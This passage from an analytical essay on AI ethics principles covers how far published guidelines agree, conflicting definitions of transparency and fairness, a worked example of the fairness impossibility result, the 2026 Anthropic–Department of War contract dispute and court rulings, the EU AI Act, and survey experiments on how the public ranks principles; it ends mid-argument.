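Dotan mentions the hope that a core set of principles would stop organisations from cherry-picking. Floridi thought the remedy was a clear, shared public standard, and welcomed the European Union's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI as the closest thing to one. He had sat on the expert group that wrote them. Once such a standard exists, an organisation in the EU can subscribe to it, and one that writes its own list instead gives people reason to ask what it wanted to leave out.

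How well this works depends on what is in the core. If reviewers build it from the most frequent principles, it will contain few that companies tend to omit, because those omissions lowered the principles' frequency. Of the 12 companies in the data from Rudschies and colleagues, 11 mention transparency, 10 privacy, 9 fairness, 8 safety and 7 accountability. A core list of these five stable headings would reveal that five companies do not mention accountability, but not that 11 never mention a way to challenge a decision, because contestability would not be on the list. A negotiated text such as UNESCO's, which also covers sustainability and human oversight, would reveal more omissions.

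A fixed list also doesn't stop an organisation from keeping a word and changing its meaning. In *Ethics Without Teeth?*, Haidar points out that fairness could appear in every country's declaration and still have no means of enforcement anywhere. A company that sells hiring software could endorse all five headings, decide for itself what each one requires, and be no easier to hold to account than before.

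Agreement on principles can become an argument against regulation. Jobin and colleagues mention the suspicion that companies use ethics guidelines to "eschew regulation altogether". *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* quotes Rodrigo Ochigame, a researcher who had worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, describing talk of "ethical AI" as "aligned strategically with a Silicon Valley effort" to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. Corrêa and colleagues allow that many of the industry's promises may be genuine. They classed 24% of their documents as self-regulation or voluntary commitments, and 20% as proposing regulation by a state.

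Shared principles can coexist with self-regulation, and a company that can point to a global consensus may seem to need no further rules. On 29 September 2026 President Trump gathered technology leaders at the White House around an AI "constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Google likewise praised "common baseline principles" and the frameworks published by the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization in the post announcing its shorter list.

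Some of this criticism goes too far. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) includes a reply to what it calls "ethics bashing", which means treating ethics as merely self-interested politics or as an alternative to law. People who write and apply laws make ethical judgements throughout, so weakening ethics would not strengthen regulation. Shared principles can also prepare the way for binding rules. Schiff and colleagues found that public bodies often wrote their documents to lay the groundwork for future regulation, and that some cited frameworks NGOs had developed.

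A core list would therefore help most against omissions, provided that the organisations likely to leave principles out did not decide what belonged on it. Precise wording matters more against quiet revisions than the number of organisations that share it. Journalists and a senator could object to Google's change in 2025 because the old text named weapons and surveillance. If Google had promised in 2018 only to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, it could have allowed the same work without changing the text.

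## What happens when a principle is made specific

Precise wording makes a promise easier to check, but it also gives people more to disagree about. Anyone who accepts a detailed rule about explaining loan refusals presumably accepts transparency, but many supporters of transparency would reject the rule. Agreement can therefore only hold steady or shrink as a principle becomes more specific, and it can shrink fast. If issuers had to make three separate choices to turn a principle into a rule, and split evenly between two options each time, only about one in eight would reach any given rule.

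### Transparency in detail

Jobin and colleagues found that documents that share a principle differ on what it means, why it matters, which issues and people it applies to, and how to carry it out. The documents differ in all four ways on transparency, which 73 of the 84 mention.

Some issuers of guidelines use "transparency" to mean that people should be able to understand how a system reaches its results, and others use it to mean that organisations should disclose information. Most want transparency in order to reduce harm and improve AI, but some mention legal benefits or public trust, and a few connect it with democracy. They also apply it to different things, including the use of data, automated decisions, and contact between people and AI systems.

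The reason for wanting transparency affects what a transparency rule should require. Letting a qualified inspector examine the system may satisfy someone who wants transparency to prevent harm, but someone who wants it for the sake of democracy needs the public to be able to see something too.

The issuers differ most on what to disclose. The table gives the number of documents that Jobin and colleagues cite for each answer.

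| What developers or users of AI should disclose | Documents cited |
|---|---|
| The system's limitations | 7 |
| How it uses data | 4 |
| Source code | 3 |
| Relevant laws | 2 |
| Investments in AI | 2 |
| The fact that AI is in use | 1 |
| The evidence for using it | 1 |
| Who is responsible for it | 1 |
| Its possible impact | 1 |

These rows cover 19 different documents, only three of which appear in more than one row. The most common answer, limitations, appears in seven documents, about a tenth of those that mention transparency. These numbers are minimums, like the earlier citation counts for fairness.

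Other issuers care more about the form of an explanation. One wants it "in non-technical terms", and two want humans to be able to audit it. Data protection offices and non-profits are the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly suggest technical solutions.

Few of these demands contradict each other. A developer could publish the source code, list the limitations and write a plain-language summary, so the low numbers are better evidence that issuers left the details unfinished than that they disagree. Still, a developer can meet one demand without meeting another, since most patients would learn nothing from the source code of a diagnostic program.

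On other points, the guidelines do contradict each other, and a developer can't follow both sides. Some issuers think people must understand AI before they can trust it, while one proposes making sure that AI meets public expectations instead. Issuers also disagree about whether an AI system could be accountable or only humans can, and about whether developers must avoid harm at all costs or may weigh it against benefits.

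### Conflicting definitions

Corrêa and colleagues give further examples from their 200 documents. The research institute of the Chinese company Tencent asks developers to explain AI decisions "when appropriate". The consultancy PwC wants people to be able to examine the data behind a system and the reasoning behind "each decision". A bank that followed Tencent's version could decide that a particular customer didn't need an explanation, but under PwC's version it would have to explain every decision.

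Definitions of fairness can differ in what they require. For the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, fairness means that AI "provides socio-economic opportunities for all". In the principles of New Zealand's AI Forum, it means that AI systems "do not unjustly harm" people. An expensive tutoring program may harm nobody unjustly, yet give no opportunity to pupils whose parents can't pay for it. The Internet Society's definition requires that those pupils have opportunities too, while the AI Forum's may not.

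Corrêa and colleagues also repeat a contrast that Fjeld and colleagues drew between two official 2018 texts on consent. An Indian discussion paper argues that people must become much more aware of how others use their data so that they can consent effectively. A Chinese white paper on AI standards mentions that AI can obtain more information about people than they agreed to share. Corrêa and colleagues take this to mean that collecting data without consent need not violate privacy, but it might equally be a warning about what AI can do. If their reading is right, the two texts support nearly opposite rules under one heading.

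Corrêa and colleagues chose these examples because they found them the most curious, and did not count how often definitions conflict. The examples therefore show that a shared heading can hide a conflict, but not how common this is.

### Two kinds of fairness that cannot both hold

Even people who agree that fairness means treating two groups alike can find that no program satisfies all of them. The reason is arithmetical.

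Suppose courts use a program to predict who will commit another crime, and apply it to two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people will reoffend, and in group B, 200 will. In each group, the program flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Reoffenders the program flags (80%) | 400 | 160 |
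| Everyone it flags | 500 | 200 |
| People it flags wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong flags as a share of those who will not reoffend | 20% | 5% |

The program is equally good at finding reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. But among people who would never have reoffended, those in group A are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in group B.

No choice of program could have avoided this while keeping the two 80% figures. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general formula in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017):

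FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

Here p is the share of the group that will reoffend. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders the program flags. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of its flags that are correct. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags. The formula gives an FPR of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. If TPR and PPV are the same in both groups, any difference in p produces a difference in FPR.

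Each measure expresses a different idea of fairness:

- Equal PPV means that a flag is equally trustworthy whichever group a person belongs to. This matters to a judge who has to act on it.
- Equal TPR means that the program is equally likely to catch reoffenders from either group, which matters to their potential victims.
- Equal FPR means that people who would not reoffend run the same risk of wrongly seeming dangerous. This matters most to those people.

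A designer who decides to equalise the false positive rates has to give up one of the other two.

| Way to equalise the false positive rate | What becomes unequal |
|---|---|
| Cut it to 5% in group A and still find 80% of reoffenders | 94% of flags are correct in group A, 80% in group B |
| Cut it to 5% in group A and keep 80% of flags correct | The program finds 20% of reoffenders in group A, 80% in group B |
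| Raise it to 20% in group B and still find 80% of reoffenders | 80% of flags are correct in group A, 50% in group B |

The dispute over the COMPAS program followed this pattern. Journalists at ProPublica criticised the program after comparing its false positive rates for Black and white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both sides could be right, because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups.

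The conflict is sometimes smaller. If 220 people in group A were going to reoffend instead of 500, group A's false positive rate would be 5.6%, compared with 5% in group B, and few people would object. The conflict disappears if the program never flags anyone wrongly. The value of p may also be wrong, since courts usually know only about arrests, and police may watch one group more closely than the other.

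But where the rates differ, someone has to choose, and a document that contains only a promise of fairness doesn't help them. Two governments could endorse the same principle and then require incompatible things of the same program.

### Tensions between principles

Different principles can conflict as well. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019), Jess Whittlestone and colleagues at the University of Cambridge argued that lists of principles are too general to guide action, and that people interpret them differently and find that they clash in practice. They suggested that researchers concentrate on those clashes, which they called tensions, and described four:

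- using data to improve services, while respecting people's privacy and autonomy
- using algorithms to make decisions more accurate, while treating people fairly and equally
- personalising services for individuals, while preserving solidarity and citizenship
- using automation to make life more convenient, while protecting people's dignity and their chance to develop their own abilities.

Almost any issuer would endorse both halves of each line. Issuers start to disagree when they have to choose between the two. A survey of principles can't detect that disagreement, because a document that lists both privacy and better services counts as supporting both.

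In a longer report for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds social research, Whittlestone and colleagues separated true dilemmas from two other situations that look like them. In a *true dilemma*, two values conflict whatever anyone does. In a *dilemma in practice*, they conflict only because current technology is limited or time and money are short. In a *false dilemma*, a third option would satisfy both.

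The distinction affects how much disagreement we should expect to last. A hospital that needs more records from a minority group but wants to protect those patients' privacy may face only a dilemma in practice, since better methods of anonymising data could let it largely achieve both aims. A company that claims it must give up privacy for accuracy may not have looked for a third option. The calculation above shows a true dilemma, which will remain as long as the two groups' rates differ and the program makes mistakes.

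Identifying a tension leaves open how to resolve it. Whittlestone and colleagues recommended involving the public in decisions about trade-offs, which makes sense if the choice depends on values rather than technical knowledge. But public consultations in two countries may well produce different answers.

### What medicine has that AI development lacks

Medicine has similar conflicts but still finds its four general principles useful. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, attributes this to four things that medicine has and AI development mostly lacks.

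Doctors and patients share at least the basic aim of making the patient well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. Private companies and their staff owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders, so working out what a principle requires becomes a competition between interests.

Doctors have argued about good conduct for centuries and revised their standards after failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed Nazi experiments on human beings. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, was paternalistic, and later editions give more weight to patients' choices. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no shared history of this kind.

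Hospitals have proven ways to turn a principle into a decision, including ethics committees, review boards and precedents. Doctors seldom reason directly from the four principles of medical ethics when treating patients. Researchers have proposed methods for building values into technology, but have mostly tried them in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker.

**Accountability.** A negligent doctor can lose their licence, and patients can sue. Software engineers in most countries need no licence, and the worst a professional association can do is expel them. Mittelstadt cites research which found that a code of ethics has a discernible effect on behaviour only when an organisation enforces it and makes it part of its culture.

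Mittelstadt concluded that the agreement on AI principles hides deep political and ethical disagreement. Fairness and dignity are "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people can sincerely and reasonably disagree about what they require. Issuers could agree on such words because they could use them without stating their conflicting views, and the disagreement appears when somebody has to apply them.

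Mittelstadt argued that wide consensus on a principle does not justify the rules people derive from it, because each step towards a rule involves a new choice that needs its own justification. Even if a survey found that every document endorsed fairness, that would not be a reason to choose equal false positive rates over equally reliable flags.

The comparison with medicine may be a little too favourable to medicine, whose institutions haven't produced the same rules everywhere. Countries with licensed doctors and ethics committees still disagree about assisted dying and about how far doctors may override a patient's family. Those institutions do provide a recognised way to reach a decision and to punish people who ignore it. Mittelstadt did not expect ethics to remove disagreement either, and thought AI developers should welcome disagreement as a sign of serious thought. Mittelstadt's proposed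 remedies were practical, such as licensing the developers of high-risk systems and collecting case studies from inside companies.

### The dispute over Claude's military use

In 2026 a dispute over two specific limits on military use of AI reached the American courts. Anthropic supplies its AI model, Claude, to US defence and intelligence agencies, and its terms for military use forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

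Anthropic's chief executive gave the reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and that where it is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, mainly because current AI is too unreliable. He said such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and offered to help make them more reliable. Anthropic could therefore lift its limit on weapons as the technology improves, but it means to keep its limit on surveillance even where the law permits more.

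The Department's position was that the law already sets the limits and a supplier should not add to them. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, called permission for all lawful purposes a "simple, commonsense request", as Common Dreams reported, and promised not to let any company "dictate the terms" of operational decisions. After an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum that this raised doubts about whether the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued similarly for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, that the armed forces face uncertainty when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

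The two sides agreed more on principles than on rules. At a meeting on 24 February, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Amodei accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. They disagreed about whether current law is a good enough rule and who may add to it. Late changes to the draft contract did not resolve the disagreement, and Anthropic said the changes made "virtually no progress" on its two limits (Fortune, 2026).

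#### OpenAI's version of the same limits

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department on 27 February and announced what looked like the same two limits, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes parts of the contract, which allow a comparison.

| | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| The Department's demand | Any lawful use | Any lawful use |
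| OpenAI's contract | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | The AI may not direct weapons on its own where law or Department policy requires human control |
| Anthropic's terms | No mass surveillance, even where it is legal | None while the technology is unreliable |

OpenAI's rule on weapons depends on what law and policy require, so it would forbid little if they required little. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, and that other safeguards matter more. Under those safeguards, the models run only in the cloud and not on the weapons themselves, OpenAI keeps control of its own safety software, and its staff stay involved.

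Based on what was known the following weekend, Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have ruled out mass surveillance "misleading at best". On 2 March OpenAI and the Department added wording that covers the deliberate tracking of Americans through purchased personal data, which was Amodei's main example. Whether the revised limit is as strict as Anthropic's depends on how people interpret "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws". A reviewer who coded the two companies' announcements by theme would have recorded agreement on both points.

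#### The rulings so far

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts, which reached different results under different laws.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had not met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. It also found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its limits on the Department, because the limits existed only in the contract. The court accepted that the Department is free to choose another supplier.

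On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The exclusion rests on a 2018 procurement law with a broader definition of risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. It also thought the government had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

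On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. For now, the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in effect, but the California court has set aside the designation.

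The two courts decided what the government may do to a supplier that insists on its own limits, not whether an AI system should select targets or assemble files on citizens. The dispute is an extreme case, with an unusually powerful customer and much political hostility, so it is weak evidence of how often companies and governments disagree over details. But it does show that two parties can fail to agree on a contract even when both could have signed a list of principles that included privacy and human control.

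### A defence of general principles

Elizabeth Seger's *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) accepts much of this criticism but still defends general principles. Seger concedes that they are a poor starting point for working out rules and design guidelines, for the reasons that critics such as Mittelstadt had given. But principles might also influence the culture in which people develop AI, and Seger thinks this is their main value.

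A culture can change without agreement on rules. Engineers who come to see checking for bias as a normal part of their work will probably catch some problems that no rule required them to look for, even if they disagree about how best to measure it. They will also find it easier to object when their colleagues already accept that fairness matters.

The research on codes of ethics that Mittelstadt cites partly supports this. If codes work only when they are part of an organisation's culture, it makes sense to look for their value in that culture. But the same research found that enforcement also matters, and most AI principles have none. Google's weapons pledge is an awkward example for Seger because at first the culture influenced the principles, which followed staff protests. The pledge then had nearly seven years to shape the culture, but the company still removed it.

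Seger's defence also means that a universal set of principles would have less to achieve. Principles that work through culture don't need to be the same everywhere, and two companies with different lists could both benefit. But a regulator deciding whether a particular program is lawful needs something more definite.

### Laws that settle the details

Legislators can settle details without waiting for everyone to agree. The European Union's AI Act bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring and, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, systems that infer people's emotions at work or in school. A company that breaks one of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

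The Act also shows how a legislature can deal with the competing versions of transparency, through duties, taking effect in stages, to give different information to different people. Developers of high-risk systems must tell the organisations that use them about accuracy and limitations. People who talk to a chatbot must be able to learn that it is a machine, unless this is obvious. People seriously affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask for an explanation. Authorities can demand the source code only if they need it and other ways of checking have failed. Most of these demands appear in the list that Jobin and colleagues compiled, and the Act turns them into duties to specific recipients.

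The Act is less specific about fairness. It requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, but does not specify which error rates should be equal. In the worked example, the developer, the people who write technical standards or eventually a court would still have to make that choice.

Mittelstadt wrote in 2019 that the principled approach to AI ethics could be called a success if a unified legal framework with clear duties towards users emerged from it. The AI Act partly fits that description. It contains enforceable duties, and its drafters drew on the expert group's guidelines for trustworthy AI, but it does not require developers to put users' interests first the way doctors must put patients' interests first.

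The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty with a wider reach, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan and other non-members took part in the negotiations, and any state may apply to join. The convention binds the states that ratify it, but its principles are about as general as those in the guidelines: dignity and autonomy, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. States must apply it to their public authorities. For private companies, each state may either apply the convention's duties directly or take other suitable measures, so two states could both comply and treat the same company differently.

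Neither text would have settled the dispute over Claude. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The convention excludes national defence and lets states exempt their national security activities. Governments have agreed on binding rules for AI partly by excluding the uses they were least willing to limit.

Any uniformity under the AI Act's detailed rules comes mostly from legal authority within a jurisdiction, rather than from convergence in people's views. The European Parliament passed the Act by 523 votes to 46, and its rules also bind people whose representatives voted against it. They bind a Californian company that sells its system in Europe, even if the company disagrees with them. Compliance can therefore make practice more uniform without changing anyone's mind.

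A country that adopted the same details voluntarily would be better evidence of convergence. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also places heavier duties on systems with a high impact on people's lives and safety. However, it has no equivalent of the EU's list of banned practices. The two legislatures agree that riskier systems need stricter rules, but so far they differ on what to forbid.

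Wider membership seems to go with vaguer commitments. UNESCO's Recommendation has the support of the most states but is not binding. The convention is binding but general, and it lets states choose how to apply it to private companies. The AI Act is the most detailed of the three and covers 27 countries that had already accepted a common legislature and court. Three texts are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that detailed agreement on AI has depended on institutions that countries built earlier for other purposes.

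## Surveys and experiments that ask people directly

Guidelines, treaties and laws record what institutions are willing to publish or enact. People affected by AI, such as loan applicants rejected by a program, seldom write AI principles, so these documents are poor evidence of what they want. Whole regions are also nearly absent from the reviews. And an organisation can list eleven principles without ranking them, so its list doesn't show which ones it would keep if it could keep only four. Researchers can ask people directly which principles they would keep.

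### A choice experiment with Jobin's eleven principles

Surveys that ask people how important privacy is work badly, because people can call every principle very important. In a discrete choice experiment, a method from economics and market research, participants choose repeatedly between two products with different features. If they tend to pick the product with a certain feature, researchers infer that they value that feature.

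Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, ran such an experiment with 829 people: 246 in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia. They took the eleven principles from Jobin's review and described each in a few short phrases. Each participant imagined one of three situations, in which an AI system helped with their medical treatment, assessed their application for a bank loan, or taught them. The participant then chose 11 times between two systems, each displaying four principles drawn at random.

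The analysis gives every principle a weight. The value V of a system is roughly the sum of the weights of its four principles, and the chance that someone picks system A over system B is

P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

Two systems of equal value each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and system A's chance rises as its value increases relative to the other's. A computer then finds the weights that best fit the 9,119 choices. Only the differences between weights matter, so Carroll and colleagues set solidarity's weight at zero and measured the other principles against it. The zero does not mean that people place no value on solidarity.

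| Principle | Documents that mention it (of 84) | Weight in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 47 | 0.226 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 0.176 |
| Transparency | 73 | 0.155 |
| Trust | 28 | 0.150 |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 0.144 |
| Responsibility | 60 | 0.124 |
| Dignity | 13 | 0.077 |
| Beneficence | 41 | 0.076 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 0.049 |
| Sustainability | 14 | 0.016 |
| Solidarity | 6 | 0 |

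The two orders are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. The five principles that appear in more than half of the documents are all among the top six in the experiment, and sustainability and solidarity are near the bottom of both lists. Privacy rises from fifth place in the documents to first in the experiment, and trust rises from eighth to fourth.

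Trust may have risen because of how the experiment worded it. In most of the documents that mention trust, the issuers want people to trust AI. The experiment instead described trust as a property of the system, which was "predictable and reliable" and had internal monitoring. The fairness description included the chance to appeal a decision, so some people who chose fairness may mainly have wanted that.

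The preferences are also weak. If two systems differed only in whether they offered privacy or solidarity, the weights predict that 56% of people would choose the one with privacy. A system with the four most popular principles would be chosen over one with the four least popular only 64% of the time. The weights in second to fifth place are too close together to rank reliably with a sample of this size.

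Participants could not ask for anything the documents leave out, because the list came from those documents. So the experiment can test the order of Jobin's principles, but not whether the list is complete.

### Differences between countries and settings

German participants' ranking was closest to the overall order. Americans gave trust about as much weight as privacy. Australians gave privacy (0.37) and non-maleficence (0.36) far more weight than anything else. In China, fairness (0.14) and transparency (0.13) ranked highest, while privacy ranked fifth and non-maleficence seventh. Participants in all four countries gave little weight to sustainability and solidarity.

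The Chinese result is hard to interpret. Most of the weights were lower in China, which could mean that participants cared less about these principles or that they chose less consistently. Comparing the principles only within China avoids that problem, but the top five weights are again too close to rank with confidence. The Chinese participants also came from a different online panel and were nearly ten years younger on average than the Americans. In the Chinese journal articles that Zhu reviewed, privacy was the most discussed issue, so scholars and users may have different concerns.

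The setting in which the AI was used mattered about as much as the country. Non-maleficence gained 0.15 when the AI system helped with medical treatment, about as much as it lost among Chinese participants. For bank loans, fairness became the most valued principle. In education, participants gave less weight to fairness, non-maleficence and transparency.

### Four groups of users

Averages can hide people who want very different things. Carroll and colleagues therefore used latent class analysis, which sorts participants into groups with similar patterns of choice. They found four:

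- 47% showed no clear preference except a slight one for responsibility. The researchers called them "ethically disengaged".
- 32% valued nearly all the principles, with fairness first and privacy fourth.
- 13% cared about privacy above all. The weights predict that they would choose it over solidarity 83% of the time.
- 8% put non-maleficence far ahead of everything else.

Privacy's first place in the overall ranking therefore depends heavily on about an eighth of the participants. Participants' general attitude to AI and self-rated knowledge of it did not predict their group, but Chinese participants were more likely than others to be in the largest one.

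Carroll and colleagues suggest that the largest group may trust institutions to oversee AI and see no need to think about each principle. They recommend regulation, certification and legal liability to satisfy these users. The choices alone only weakly support this reading, because people who thought all eleven principles equally essential, or who got bored and clicked at random, would show the same lack of preference. The description of responsibility was also unusually concrete. It stated that developers would accept legal liability for any malfunction, which may have made it stand out from vaguer descriptions.

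### The public and the people who build AI

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, earlier compared the American public with AI practitioners. They too started from Jobin's list, but dropped trust and added performance, meaning how well a system does its job. Participants picked the five values they considered most important from a list of 12. After removing inattentive participants, the researchers had 516 people from a sample matched to the US population, 607 crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) and 140 practitioners.

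In the matched sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners were less likely to pick safety and performance, and more likely to pick fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity. Half of the practitioners leaned liberal, compared with a quarter of the public sample, and this political difference explained about 27% of the gap over fairness.

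The public put performance near the top, though it is not on Jobin's list. Guidelines have not ignored it, since it overlaps with reliability, a theme Corrêa and colleagues found in 78% of their documents. But a core list built only from Jobin's themes would omit something ordinary users care about a great deal.

Jakesch and colleagues also asked what developers should do when two values conflict, which most documents leave open. Majorities put privacy ahead of both performance and fairness, and safety ahead of autonomy and transparency. The public sample split almost evenly between fairness and performance. Participants overall favored performance for medical systems and film recommendations, but fairness for bank loans and advertising. The later experiment by Carroll and colleagues also found fairness most valued for loans, which makes that result more believable.

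Practitioners do not always favour fairness. *AI Where It Matters* (2025) surveyed software developers, who chose five of eight principles for AI tools they would use in their own work. Reliability and safety came first with 85%, followed by privacy and security with 77%, and only 32% chose fairness. One developer explained that "the basics aren't even done well" yet. These developers were answering as users of AI, and their priorities look more like the American public's than those of Jakesch's practitioners.

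The newest comparison, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners on whether companies should be allowed to train AI on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour, compared with 64% and 31% among practitioners. Loakman and Lin note that practitioners may have a conflict of interest, since easier access to data could help their careers. Participants were recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and most were European, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The 26-point gap in opposition is still large, and a general question about whether people value "privacy" or "responsibility" might have missed it.

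Evidence about practitioners is generally limited. A review of industry research, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), found only four papers that explicitly compared how practitioners rank different principles. Many of the studies that reported participants' gender and race had samples too Western, white and male to represent practitioners worldwide.

### Larger samples and other countries

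Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a choice experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They tested options for regulation, not ethical principles. Participants compared proposals that aimed at either innovation or safety, gave control to either governments or technology companies, and applied at either the national or the international level.

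People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and weaker in India. People in China also chose safety more often, but the difference there could have been due to chance.

Participants agreed less about who should be in charge. Those in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government control, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Chinese participants preferred national rules, Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones, and participants in the other five countries favoured international rules. As with the published documents, people agreed more on a general aim than on how to achieve it.

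How people rank principles depends a lot on how researchers put the question. *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption* (Pruski, Woolley and Withers, 2025) asked 179 members of the public and 130 health professionals in Wales to rank all of Jobin's principles except trust. Both groups put beneficence and non-maleficence first, followed by autonomy and responsibility, with solidarity and environmental impact last. Beneficence had come only eighth in the four-country experiment. One likely reason for the difference is that the Welsh participants were all thinking about healthcare, where the purpose of the system is to do good.

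Pruski and colleagues also asked people to say in their own words what would help or hinder the use of AI. The most common answer about what would help was evidence that the technology works, followed by keeping humans in charge. People also worried that care would become less personal. Open questions like these can reveal concerns that a fixed list leaves out. However, the Welsh sample was not random, and about two thirds of respondents already supported AI in healthcare.

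*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) repeated a Danish choice experiment with 596 people in Singapore. Whether the doctor or the AI system was responsible for decisions mattered most (31.5% of the total importance), followed by how well someone could explain the system's suggestions (27.7%) and whether anyone had tested the system for discrimination (15.9%). The Danish experiment had produced the same order, which is some evidence that the order holds across two quite different cultures.

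In Singapore, the quality of the system's suggestions counted for only about 9%, but every system on offer was at least as good as a doctor, so nobody had to give up accuracy to get an explanation. That may be why the result seems to contradict the American and Welsh ones. Toh and colleagues cite an American study in which people did have to choose between accuracy and explanation in high-stakes cases, and preferred accuracy.

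### Consumer preferences and moral judgements

People may not act on the preferences they report. As Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, many who say they value privacy still use services that put it at risk. Their answers can also be unstable. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), 1,789 American adults saw pairs of values for AI and chose one value from each pair. Each pair appeared twice, with the order reversed. On average, participants gave the same answer both times for 79% of the pairs. They took longer on the pairs where their answers changed, which suggests they were undecided rather than careless.

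When people rank principles with fixed descriptions, they also can't say what each principle means to them. Oguine and colleagues instead asked their 14 experts to define common values for their own cultures, and several understood fairness as equal access and representation, not equal results.

Even a stable preference may not be a moral judgement. Carroll and colleagues asked people which system they would prefer for their own treatment, loan or education. Privacy, fairness and safety protect the person choosing, while sustainability and solidarity mostly benefit others. Someone could reasonably choose the safer medical system for themselves and still believe the law should require every system to save energy.

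Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers of health systems for Western users can give sustainability and solidarity a lower priority. Their description of solidarity included respect for workers' rights, but they asked prospective users, not workers. Their advice may still be sound for attracting customers.

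## Whether agreement would make a principle valid everywhere

A preference, like an endorsement in a published document, is a fact about what some people want. It is a separate question what everyone ought to do. Suppose reviewers got the best result they could hope for and found one principle, say fairness, in every AI ethics document in the world. Fjeld and colleagues came close, with fairness in all 36 of theirs. To conclude that fairness is valid everywhere, they would still need an argument like this one:

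1. Every document endorses fairness.
2. If every document endorses a principle, everyone endorses it.
3. If everyone endorses a principle, it is valid for everyone.
4. So fairness is valid for everyone.
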